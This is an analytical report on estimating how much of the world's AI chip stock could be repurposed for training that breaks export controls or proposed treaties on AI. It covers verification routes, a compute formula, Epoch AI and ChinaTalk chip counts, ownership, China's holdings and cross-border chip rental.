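# Estimating how much general compute could be repurposed for unsanctioned AI training

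## What is being estimated

Most specialised AI chips sit in commercial and cloud data centres doing permitted work, but the same chips could train a model that a law, an export control or an international agreement prohibits. Analysts who work on such rules want to know how much of this *general compute* (computing capacity built or rented for ordinary commercial, cloud or research work) an actor could turn to *unsanctioned training*, meaning training that breaks a rule in force. The United States began restricting sales of high-performance chips to China in October 2022, but treaties that would cap the size of training runs are still proposals, and analysts make many of these estimates in advance to see whether such a treaty could hold.

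The question took its present form in 2023, when Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed that governments check training through the chips themselves. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) This is difficult because harmless and forbidden training runs need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Shavit compared the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same type of centrifuge makes reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how long it runs and in what configuration. Under his scheme, software built into each chip would occasionally record the piece of the model in its memory, the owner would keep a record of every training run, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips against those records. Inspectors can only check chips they know about, so he also proposed tracking chips from the factory onward.

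In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviews the record of nuclear inspections and finds a failure that is highly relevant here. The International Atomic Energy Agency's older safeguards concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. Baker adds that every weapons programme missed in this way ended or came to light before it produced a weapon, and that the stronger systems that followed have no known major failure. However, a successful deception would not appear in the record.

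### Chips, operations and speed

*Compute* is computing power, and it attracts regulators because they can count it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases its case partly on the fact that chips are physical objects that inspectors can identify and track, and that anyone can look up a chip's speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Talent, by contrast, is very hard to quantify.

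The basic unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on the kind of number that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures the size of a job, while *FLOP/s*, or operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware. People often confuse the two because the abbreviations look alike. A *compute threshold*, the level above which a rule applies, can use either. The EU's AI Act uses total FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and the model's provider then has extra duties. A threshold in FLOP/s would apply to the hardware, whatever job it was doing.

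Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the *H100-equivalent* or H100e, named after a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps public counts in this unit. Its *AI chip sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. An 8-bit operation works on numbers stored in eight binary digits, and halving the digits roughly doubles the speed. Much training uses 16-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak is close to 10^15 FLOP/s. A chip that is unusually fast at 8 bits will therefore look better in H100e than it would in a 16-bit training run.

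H100e also measures only arithmetic. A newer index, listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, also accounts for memory and communication between chips, to compare hardware for running models on long, multi-step tasks. On that index, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. So a stock of chips can become much better at one job than its H100e count suggests.

The two jobs that matter here are training and inference. *Training* creates a model by processing a large body of data and gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' questions. A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across many chips, which must exchange results throughout the run. The network that carries this traffic is the *interconnect*. Inference needs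 far less communication between chips, as Shavit points out, and operators can spread it over smaller, separate sites. A data centre built for inference may therefore have plenty of FLOP/s but lack the interconnect that a large training run needs.

Even a well-linked cluster never reaches its peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. *Utilisation* is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts it between 20% and 60% for language models.

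### Three routes to the same training run

An actor who wants to train a forbidden model could get the compute in three ways.

One case is open redirection, in which a government leaves an agreement, or stops honouring it, and orders known data centres to switch from serving customers to training. The government hides nothing, so the estimate doesn't need to include the odds of detection. It depends on how many of the chips have good enough links for training, how much paying work the government is willing to shut off, and how long the other parties take to respond.

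An operator could also run unreported training in a data centre whose site and chips it has declared. To detect this, inspectors can check that permitted activity explains all large-scale use of the chips, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls "compute accounting". The operator could then hide only as much compute as falls within the inspectors' margin of error.

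The remaining route is undeclared compute, meaning chips or whole data centres that the monitoring authority does not know about. Some of these chips may have been diverted from legal sales channels to buyers who are barred from having them. Others may predate any tracking; Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which governments might be unable to locate. Because inspectors cannot measure computing at sites they have not found, an estimate has to start from the difference between the number of chips made and the number whose location is known, and from how large a data centre could be without being noticed.

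The verification literature quite consistently distinguishes unnoticed use from undeclared compute. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres as separate violations, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues make the same distinction. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 possible checks, also separates covert projects from the use of declared chips.

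Open redirection gets much less attention because of an assumption about who breaks the rules. Shavit models the rule-breaker as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for someone who will cheat only if they can still appear compliant. That model is reasonable for a company under domestic law, but it does not fit a government that has stopped caring about appearances. Better inspection technology hardly changes the estimate for such a government.

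Averaging over the three routes would hide the weakest part of a monitoring system. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out that the system is only about as strong as that part, because a rational violator picks the route with the lowest chance of detection. They also note that a small violation through each route could add up to a large one, and they propose a buffer, for example setting the limit for each route at half the overall limit. An analyst therefore needs a separate estimate for each route and then an assessment of how far an actor could combine them.

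Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, approach the problem from the enforcer's side. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip from which most AI chips descend.) Their paper, from July 2026, starts from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be inside a control regime, a set of facilities under monitoring. They divide the enforcer's work into three problems:

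- *Preventing escape from control*, which succeeds when no monitored facility breaks the agreement.
- *Preventing uncontrolled acquisition*, which succeeds when all new chips above the threshold go into monitored facilities.
- *Detecting hidden capacity*, which succeeds when the enforcer finds all existing chips above the threshold and brings them in.

Open redirection and unnoticed use are both forms of escape. Undeclared compute counts as uncontrolled acquisition while the chips are new and as hidden capacity once they are installed.

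Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as thresholds fall, detecting hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail, because smaller hidden facilities look more like ordinary buildings, while monitored chips carry their own checks at any threshold. This seems right for an actor who still pretends to comply. Their confidence about preventing escape is harder to share when the actor stops pretending. It rests on complete shutdown as a last resort, in which someone cuts the power to a whole facility from a single point. This requires the host government's consent, or at least its inability to object. The paper considers only technical feasibility and sets sovereignty aside, so it does not really test the case in which the government withdraws its consent.

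### The formula

Erben and colleagues give the standard way to calculate the size of a training run from its hardware, which is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration and the utilisation. A second method multiplies the number of weights in use by the amount of training data and then by six. The two usually agree to within a factor of two, but the second requires knowledge of the model, and an outsider estimating what somebody *could* train has no model to examine.

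For general compute the hardware method needs three more factors:

**training FLOP = chips in H100e × share the actor can reach × share usable without being stopped × efficiency of the linked hardware × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time**

The *number of chips* is the stock the calculation starts from, and *peak FLOP/s per chip* is the maximum speed of one H100 in the number format the training run would use.

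The *share the actor can reach* depends on ownership, location and legal power, which often give different actors control over the same chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because a developer may rent most of what it runs on. A company can reach the chips it owns or rents, while a government might reach every chip on its territory by compelling several firms to contribute.

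The *share usable without being stopped* is the hardest factor to estimate, partly because it depends on the chance that inspectors notice, which usually rises with the amount of compute used. An estimate of this share therefore needs to state the chance of detection it assumes. Shavit designed his inspections to catch a large violation with 90% probability, which leaves the violator a one in ten chance of escaping detection. Whether that compute counts as "usable" depends on how much risk the violator will accept. For open redirection, the factor instead means the share that keeps running until somebody intervenes.

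The *efficiency of the linked hardware* covers what an actor loses by training on chips that were not assembled for the purpose, such as losses from slow links, multiple sites or mixed chip models. *Utilisation* covers the ordinary losses of a purpose-built cluster. If an analyst takes a utilisation figure from a run on scattered hardware, that figure already includes the loss from poor links, so the efficiency factor should be one to avoid counting the loss twice.

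*Time* is how long the run lasts. Erben and colleagues estimate that current large runs last two to four months and think runs longer than a year are unlikely. An unsanctioned run may have less time if other parties can stop it.

The four factors of the original equation are fairly well constrained. Utilisation, the least certain, varies by about a factor of three. The two shares could lie almost anywhere between zero and one, and they account for most disagreement about the final figure. The factors also depend on each other. A longer run needs fewer chips but gives inspectors more opportunities to look, so an analyst cannot choose the most favourable value for each factor and multiply them.

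The product is also an upper limit on the compute available to train the final model. Developers use a good deal of compute on experiments they discard, and Erben and colleagues recommend leaving it out when comparing a model's compute with a threshold. For an actor who starts from scratch, the compute for such experiments would have to come out of the same total.

### A fraction of what?

People often state the result as the percentage of AI compute that could go to forbidden training. This percentage means little without its denominator, and at least three denominators are in use.

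Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI compute above 15 million H100e in January 2026. No single actor commands all of that, so a percentage of the world stock tends to make any one actor's options look small. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The same chips could therefore be reported as 1% of the world's compute, roughly 10% of China's, or about 1.4% of America's.

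The monitored stock, meaning the chips that inspectors know about, is the natural denominator for unnoticed use. Undeclared chips are outside that stock by definition, so undeclared compute cannot be expressed as a share of it. An analyst can still compare the sizes of the two, but the ratio could in principle exceed 100%.

A small fraction of compute can be enough to break a rule, whichever total it is measured against. Shavit calculated that 314 H100s running for a year at full utilisation would perform about 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Real runs achieve lower utilisation, so they would need between 500 and 1,600 chips for the same year. Even 1,600 chips would be about one ten-thousandth of the world stock.

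How small a fraction is enough depends on the compute threshold, which varies widely between proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which name a figure, and the outright bans among them start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. For a run of fixed length, that is a thousandfold difference in the number of chips. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban runs from 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. The draft would also require monitoring of runs from 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in about a week. A 1% error in the count of the world's chips is 150,000 H100e, more than nine thousand times the 16 needed for such a run.

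## How many AI chips exist and who owns them

The formula starts from the number of chips, which is an estimate because chipmakers do not consistently disclose their sales. Koopmanschap and Barten take the number from Epoch AI, which keeps separate public databases of chip sales and chip owners. Epoch AI builds both from company accounts, press reports and analysts' estimates. It does not track individual chips to their destinations, so its figures provide limited information about hidden stock.

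### From revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales database describes a separate calculation for each chipmaker, because they disclose different information. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of total AI compute by Epoch AI's count. Every quarter, Nvidia reports its revenue from data-centre computing hardware separately from its revenue from networking equipment. Computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's comments to investors. For example, Nvidia said that Blackwell, then its newest generation, made up nearly 70% of computing revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Epoch AI then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price to get the number of chips.

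The price is the hardest part to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and its successor, the H200. That would be 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 5 million at $25,000. Reported prices vary by more than that, partly because some include a whole server. So Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with prices and other inputs drawn from plausible ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. It publishes the median result and a range that contains 90% of them.

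In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed shipment figures that outsiders can use to check Epoch AI's model. Through October, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it is close for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell chips because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so the 3 million used here is half his figure.

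Estimating the number of Google's chips, called TPUs, takes a less direct method. Google designs them and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, which earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 financial year. Broadcom's executives have said that 65–70% of this kind of revenue comes from custom chips. Meta, the other main customer, spent about $987 million with Broadcom, which is public only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. This leaves roughly $7–7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI estimates the price per chip by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the costs of silicon, memory and packaging. Its estimate for the TPUv7, a model from late 2025, is $12,000. One research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

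Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that its Trainium2 chips numbered 1.4 million. Epoch AI had previously estimated about 2.5 million from satellite images of Amazon's data centres, company statements and analysts' reports. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that it lowered the figure in March. A careful outside estimate was therefore too high by a factor of 1.8, although Amazon was not trying to hide anything. Estimates for the Chinese company Huawei differ even more. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department gave 200,000, possibly counting only chips made entirely within China.

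### Converting to H100e, and the latest totals

Epoch AI then converts each model to H100e by its peak 8-bit speed. A TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. The conversion lowers the count for weaker chips. Nvidia weakened its H20 chip so that it could legally sell it in China, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts Chinese purchases at about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100e, or 0.15 H100e per chip.

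The earlier total of over 15 million H100e dates from 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI has since put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e, including more than 10 million sold in 2025. Most of the increase probably comes from counting later sales, because the Nvidia data available in January ran only to October 2025 and the later total includes the rest of the year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the last quarter of 2025 alone would have added roughly 3.4 million H100e. Revisions had a smaller net effect. Lowering the Trainium2 estimate removed about 0.7 million H100e, while a new model of TPU production raised the estimate of Google's compute by 36%, or up to a million H100e.

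Koopmanschap and Barten use a total of 20.2 million "chips", but the figure is almost certainly in H100e. They cite Epoch AI's ownership database, which gives its headline totals in H100e, and their breakdown only makes sense in that unit. They attribute 1.12 million to China, but Chinese customers bought more H20s alone than that. In H100e, 1.12 million roughly matches the sum of China's legally bought Nvidia chips (about 400,000) and Huawei chips (710,000).

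The 20.2 million figure is for the end of 2025, and the stock has grown a lot since. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the cumulative total would have reached about 35 million H100e by the end of September 2026. This is an extrapolation, but it shows how quickly any percentage of the world stock goes out of date.

### Who owns them

Most AI chips belong to the *hyperscalers*, the companies with the largest fleets of data centres. In the United States these are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google has the most, with around 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that comes from Google's own TPUs.

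Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are easy to assign to owners, because through 2025 each company kept the chips it designed. Nvidia sells to many buyers, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership database estimates each buyer's share of the chips from its share of Nvidia's revenue. For example, analysts attributed about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024 to Microsoft. Data-centre products made up about 88% of that total, and Microsoft presumably bought only those products, so its share of data-centre revenue was about 21%. Epoch AI assigns Microsoft roughly that share of Nvidia's chips, excluding the versions made for China.

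A small correction follows, because large buyers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by this factor:

**(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)**

With *h* at about one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. Epoch AI also compares the shares with each company's total capital spending. It raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11% to about 13% because, at 11%, Meta would have been spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI building boom.

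There is enough public information about two smaller owners, xAI and CoreWeave, to estimate their holdings directly. xAI, the AI developer that merged with SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100e in its two large data centres around Memphis at the end of 2025. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, regularly discloses its electrical capacity, which can be used to estimate how many chips it has. At the end of 2024 it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts, and a year later it had 850 megawatts. After allowing for the greater power draw of newer chips, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100e installed, or 852,000 including chips waiting for a data centre. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the installed chips should have earned CoreWeave about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

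Published figures for the hyperscalers' share range from about 50% to 71%, mostly because they use different dates and denominators. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers held 63% of all AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. A figure of about two-thirds for late 2025 probably reflects an error in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) explains that, until a correction on 15 April, the database did not subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e. Dividing the five companies' 14.3 million H100e by the inflated total of 21.2 million gives 68%.

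Some of the lower figures cover only Nvidia's chips. The five own around 60% of Nvidia compute, less than their share of all compute, because Google and Amazon also have their own chips. Nvidia reported figures of about 50% to investors for much of 2025, but these are shares of revenue. They also usually cover "large cloud providers", a group that Epoch AI takes to exclude Meta. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia included all five and reported slightly over 50%.

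Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database lists rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out, so most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use appears under companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. The database also does not record which country a chip is in, so a government that wanted to know which chips it could seize or switch off would need to find their locations separately.

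### The chips without a named owner

Koopmanschap and Barten use these data to estimate how many chips could be untracked. Of the 20.2 million H100e, they count 15.7 million as traced to an owning company and 4.5 million as untraced. The traced total matches the combined holdings of the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI.

| Owner at the end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
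| Five US hyperscalers | 14.3 | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese customers, official sales | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other | 3.36 | 17% |

The last two rows make up the untraced 4.5 million, but most of those chips are probably not hidden. The Chinese row has no company names because Epoch AI left the breakdown by customer for later work. "Other" is what remains after subtracting the owners that Epoch AI models separately. It includes publicly known chips, such as the 120,000 H100e that Tesla told investors it had for training and the AMD chips in El Capitan, a supercomputer at an American national laboratory.

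Smaller cloud companies such as Lambda and Nebius probably own much of the rest, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that there are at least dozens of them. Another large group is what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States promote but companies mostly own. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. If Nvidia supplied 60% of the 10 million H100e sold that year, 15% of that would be around 900,000 H100e, although many of these chips belong to the same small cloud companies. An inspector with the legal power to demand sales records could presumably identify most such owners, though outside researchers have not listed them.

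Koopmanschap and Barten note that much of the 4.5 million could be traced and conclude that "on the order of a million" chips remain unaccounted for. They use this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They reached one million by judging how much further tracing would find, not by calculation. The order of magnitude seems reasonable, but the data would fit 300,000 or 2 million about as well.

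One reason is that the residual is a small difference between large numbers. The Oracle mistake alone added a million H100e to "Other", as much as the total Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for. The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia compute is also an estimate. Nvidia's chips make up at least 12 million of the H100e total, so if the true share were 55% instead of 60%, another 600,000 H100e would move into "Other".

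Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. It assumes that none of them came from sales credited to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. On that assumption, they all came from the "Other" category and make up between 9% and 48% of it.

The million is not a strict upper limit either, because a chip with a named owner can still be in an unknown place. Epoch AI attributes a share of Nvidia's sales to Microsoft without checking that the chips are in Microsoft's buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Epoch's separate catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the 20.2 million. But one actor would need to have collected nearly every missing chip in the world to build a single hidden cluster of a million H100e, so the figure is more useful as a limit on the total hidden stock than as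 an estimate of the size of any one site.

### How much China has

Analysts have studied China most closely because American export controls aim to limit its supply. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, estimates 2.8 million H100e (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about 14% of a total of 20 million. The estimates differ mainly because they count different things.

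| Source of compute, in million H100e | Epoch AI | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Chips made in China | 0.71 (Huawei only) | 0.90 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.3 to 1.6, listed separately | 0.45 (range 0.19 to 1.35) |
| Chips rented abroad | not counted | 1.03 (range 0.6 to 1.8) |

The first two rows agree quite well, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's data for legal purchases and for Huawei. Most of the difference in the second row comes from smaller Chinese chipmakers. For example, ChinaTalk attributes about 70,000 H100e to Alibaba's chip business and 44,000 to Cambricon.

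The largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's estimate is computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk simulated it from reports about individual data centres, many of them in Southeast Asia, then scaled up the result to allow for unreported ones. The world total already includes these chips under Oracle and their other owners, so adding them to China's stock would count them twice. Whether to include them depends on the question, because a Chinese company can use a cluster it rents in Malaysia today, but Beijing could not count on keeping that access if relations broke down.

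Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's estimate falls to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 10% from customs records, although those records may cover a slightly different period. So China probably holds about a tenth of the world's AI compute, with smuggling as the main uncertainty.

For a second ChinaTalk estimate, Nick Corvino instead worked out how much compute China would need to train and run the models that its companies offer, and he also arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk reports that the two authors compared notes only after they had finished. Their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two counts that share the same sales data, but the uncertainties are wide enough that some of it could be luck. ChinaTalk claims confidence only within an order of magnitude.

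China's official compute total is not clear evidence of a large stock of chips that Western analysts have missed. China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* cites a total of 1,882 exaflops from China's industry ministry (one exaflop here means 10^18 operations per second) and argues that this exceeds Western estimates by too much for methodology alone to explain. However, if the ministry counts 16-bit operations, at which an H100 peaks at about 10^15 per second, the total converts to about 1.9 million H100e, which almost matches ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China. This comparison is weak evidence because it depends on the number format and on which machines the ministry includes.

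Chinese-made chips are unlikely to add much to China's share of AI compute soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China's share therefore depends heavily on how many foreign chips it can buy, rent or smuggle.

### From chips sold to chips that work

All these totals count chips sold, but training a model requires chips that are installed and working. They also compare chips by peak arithmetic speed alone, which understates the H20's usefulness. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference because of its fast memory. The totals may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, since it is unclear whether they reach their advertised speeds in practice. Even the published 16-bit speeds for one Huawei model, the Ascend 910B, range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second.

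Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have failed or been retired, but this makes little difference to the total because most of the stock is new. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so chips sold before 2024 make up only around 9% of the 20.2 million. Many of these older chips are probably still in use, since the think tank IFP notes that developers have kept training leading models on older generations for roughly four years. Retirements will matter more if growth slows and the stock ages.

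The delay before installation is a larger problem. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach their owner, who needs a building with enough power to run them. In early 2025 CoreWeave took about three months to put new chips to work, and by the end of the year Epoch AI put the delay at about five weeks. If the whole industry took three months, everything sold in the last quarter of 2025, about 17% of the cumulative total, would still have been idle at the end of the year. The count also excludes chips that Nvidia has not yet delivered, which is a smaller error in the other direction. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

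The sales database does not include the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, or those of Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks the missing designers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. But 10% would be about 2 million H100e, twice the amount that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for. The records also begin only in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most other designers, so an actor's large stock of earlier chips would not appear in them.

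The count also leaves out ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards, which gamers buy and some researchers use for AI. Both are numerous, but dedicated AI chips are much better suited to AI work, and close to 90% of Nvidia's recent revenue has come from data-centre products. The 4.5 million figure from Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis also excludes both.

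## What the chips are used for and how much could be openly redirected

The company that owns an AI chip is often not the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while the AI laboratories at Google and Meta get only some of their parent companies' chips. An analyst estimating how much compute an actor could openly switch to training therefore has to find out who uses the chips, what they use them for, and who could order a change.

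### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published on 9 September, estimates the compute available to five American *frontier* developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The figures combine compute for research, training and inference, and they include any idle chips.

| Developer, end of 2025 | Million H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
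|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Its own disclosures of electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google's chips and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | A competitor's estimate of its electrical power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Meta's chips and a rough guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | Company statements about two large sites |

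OpenAI's figure has fairly good support because OpenAI has disclosed its capacity as electrical power, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips each year as Nvidia was selling, allows a few months for installation, and divides by the power each chip needs in a working server. This puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at about 17 times its level at the end of 2023. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the 2025 figure from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion that year, and got 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000 H100e.

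The evidence on Anthropic is weaker and comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. Epoch AI estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, which makes a total above one million H100e for Anthropic plausible.

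Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind gets 1.58 million H100e, or 46% of Google's working fleet. Google owns 5 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that 69% of it was operational. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets 35% of that half, mostly to run its Gemini models for business customers, and 57% of the other half. The split for Meta is at least as uncertain, because much of its compute runs *recommender systems*, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see, and part of the evidence for their share is a set of offhand remarks on a podcast.

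The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if chips took three months to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if they took six. The five developers therefore had between 38% and 51% of the compute in operation. Epoch AI concludes that they probably had less than half.

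That leaves roughly 6 to 10 million H100e with everybody else. Epoch AI doesn't break this down by use, but likely uses include recommender systems, smaller language-model developers, image and video generation, biology and robotics. An agreement that monitored only the leading laboratories would not cover any of this capacity.

### Research, training and inference

OpenAI is the only developer for which Epoch AI has published a split of compute between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so R&D took nearly three-quarters of the total. In 2025 the two took roughly equal shares.

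These shares are approximate. The 2024 figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors that September and include a projection for the final quarter. OpenAI reported $1 billion of research compute as a cost spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two, so it doubled the figure. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* uses about 40% for inference, while the newer work uses about half. The shares measure spending, and a dollar spent on experiments may buy fewer operations than one spent on a well-run training job. The split also probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers.

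For Anthropic, Epoch AI says only that most compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. No comparable figure exists for the other three or for the millions of chips outside the five, so applying OpenAI's half-and-half split to the world's chips would be a guess.

Most R&D compute also does not go to training as compute thresholds define it. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three developers' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. Those runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and unreleased models. Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

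So a developer could run a far larger training job by stopping its experiments, without turning away any customers. Half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100e. In 100 days, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform about 3 × 10^27 operations, three times the highest threshold among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. This assumes that all the chips could work on one model, which they probably couldn't, because OpenAI's capacity is spread over several sites. The developer would also have to know what to train. Denain and Wu suggest that a company that copies the leaders might skip much of the experimentation, but their data are inconclusive because MiniMax's higher share fits the idea and Z.ai's doesn't.

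### Chips rented across borders

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e abroad, as much compute as Meta's laboratory has in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100e are available for anyone to rent commercially. It starts with the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which leaves 16 million, and then subtracts the compute reserved for America's leading developers. If both estimates are right, Chinese companies use about a ninth of the rental market.

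A report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collects press coverage of several individual deals, which give an idea of the scale. Alibaba was reportedly training its latest Qwen models in data centres in Southeast Asia. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reportedly using the company Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Aolani had about $100 million worth of hardware before the deal. The B200s would count as roughly 80,000 to 90,000 H100e, so ChinaTalk's total would require about a dozen clusters of that size.

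The committee observes that Chinese companies tend to train their most advanced models on American chips abroad and to use Chinese chips for less demanding inference. The committee argues for tighter controls and so has a reason to stress the problem, but if it is right, a larger share of the million rented chips is already used for training than in an ordinary cloud fleet.

Renting chips differs from acquiring them in law as well as in accounting. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* explains that a Chinese company may lease chips it could not legally import, as long as a compliant third party owns and manages them. The United States had planned to treat such leases as violations but withdrew the rule in May 2025. Training on rented chips therefore doesn't break the export controls as they stand, though it could break a treaty that capped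 the size of training runs.

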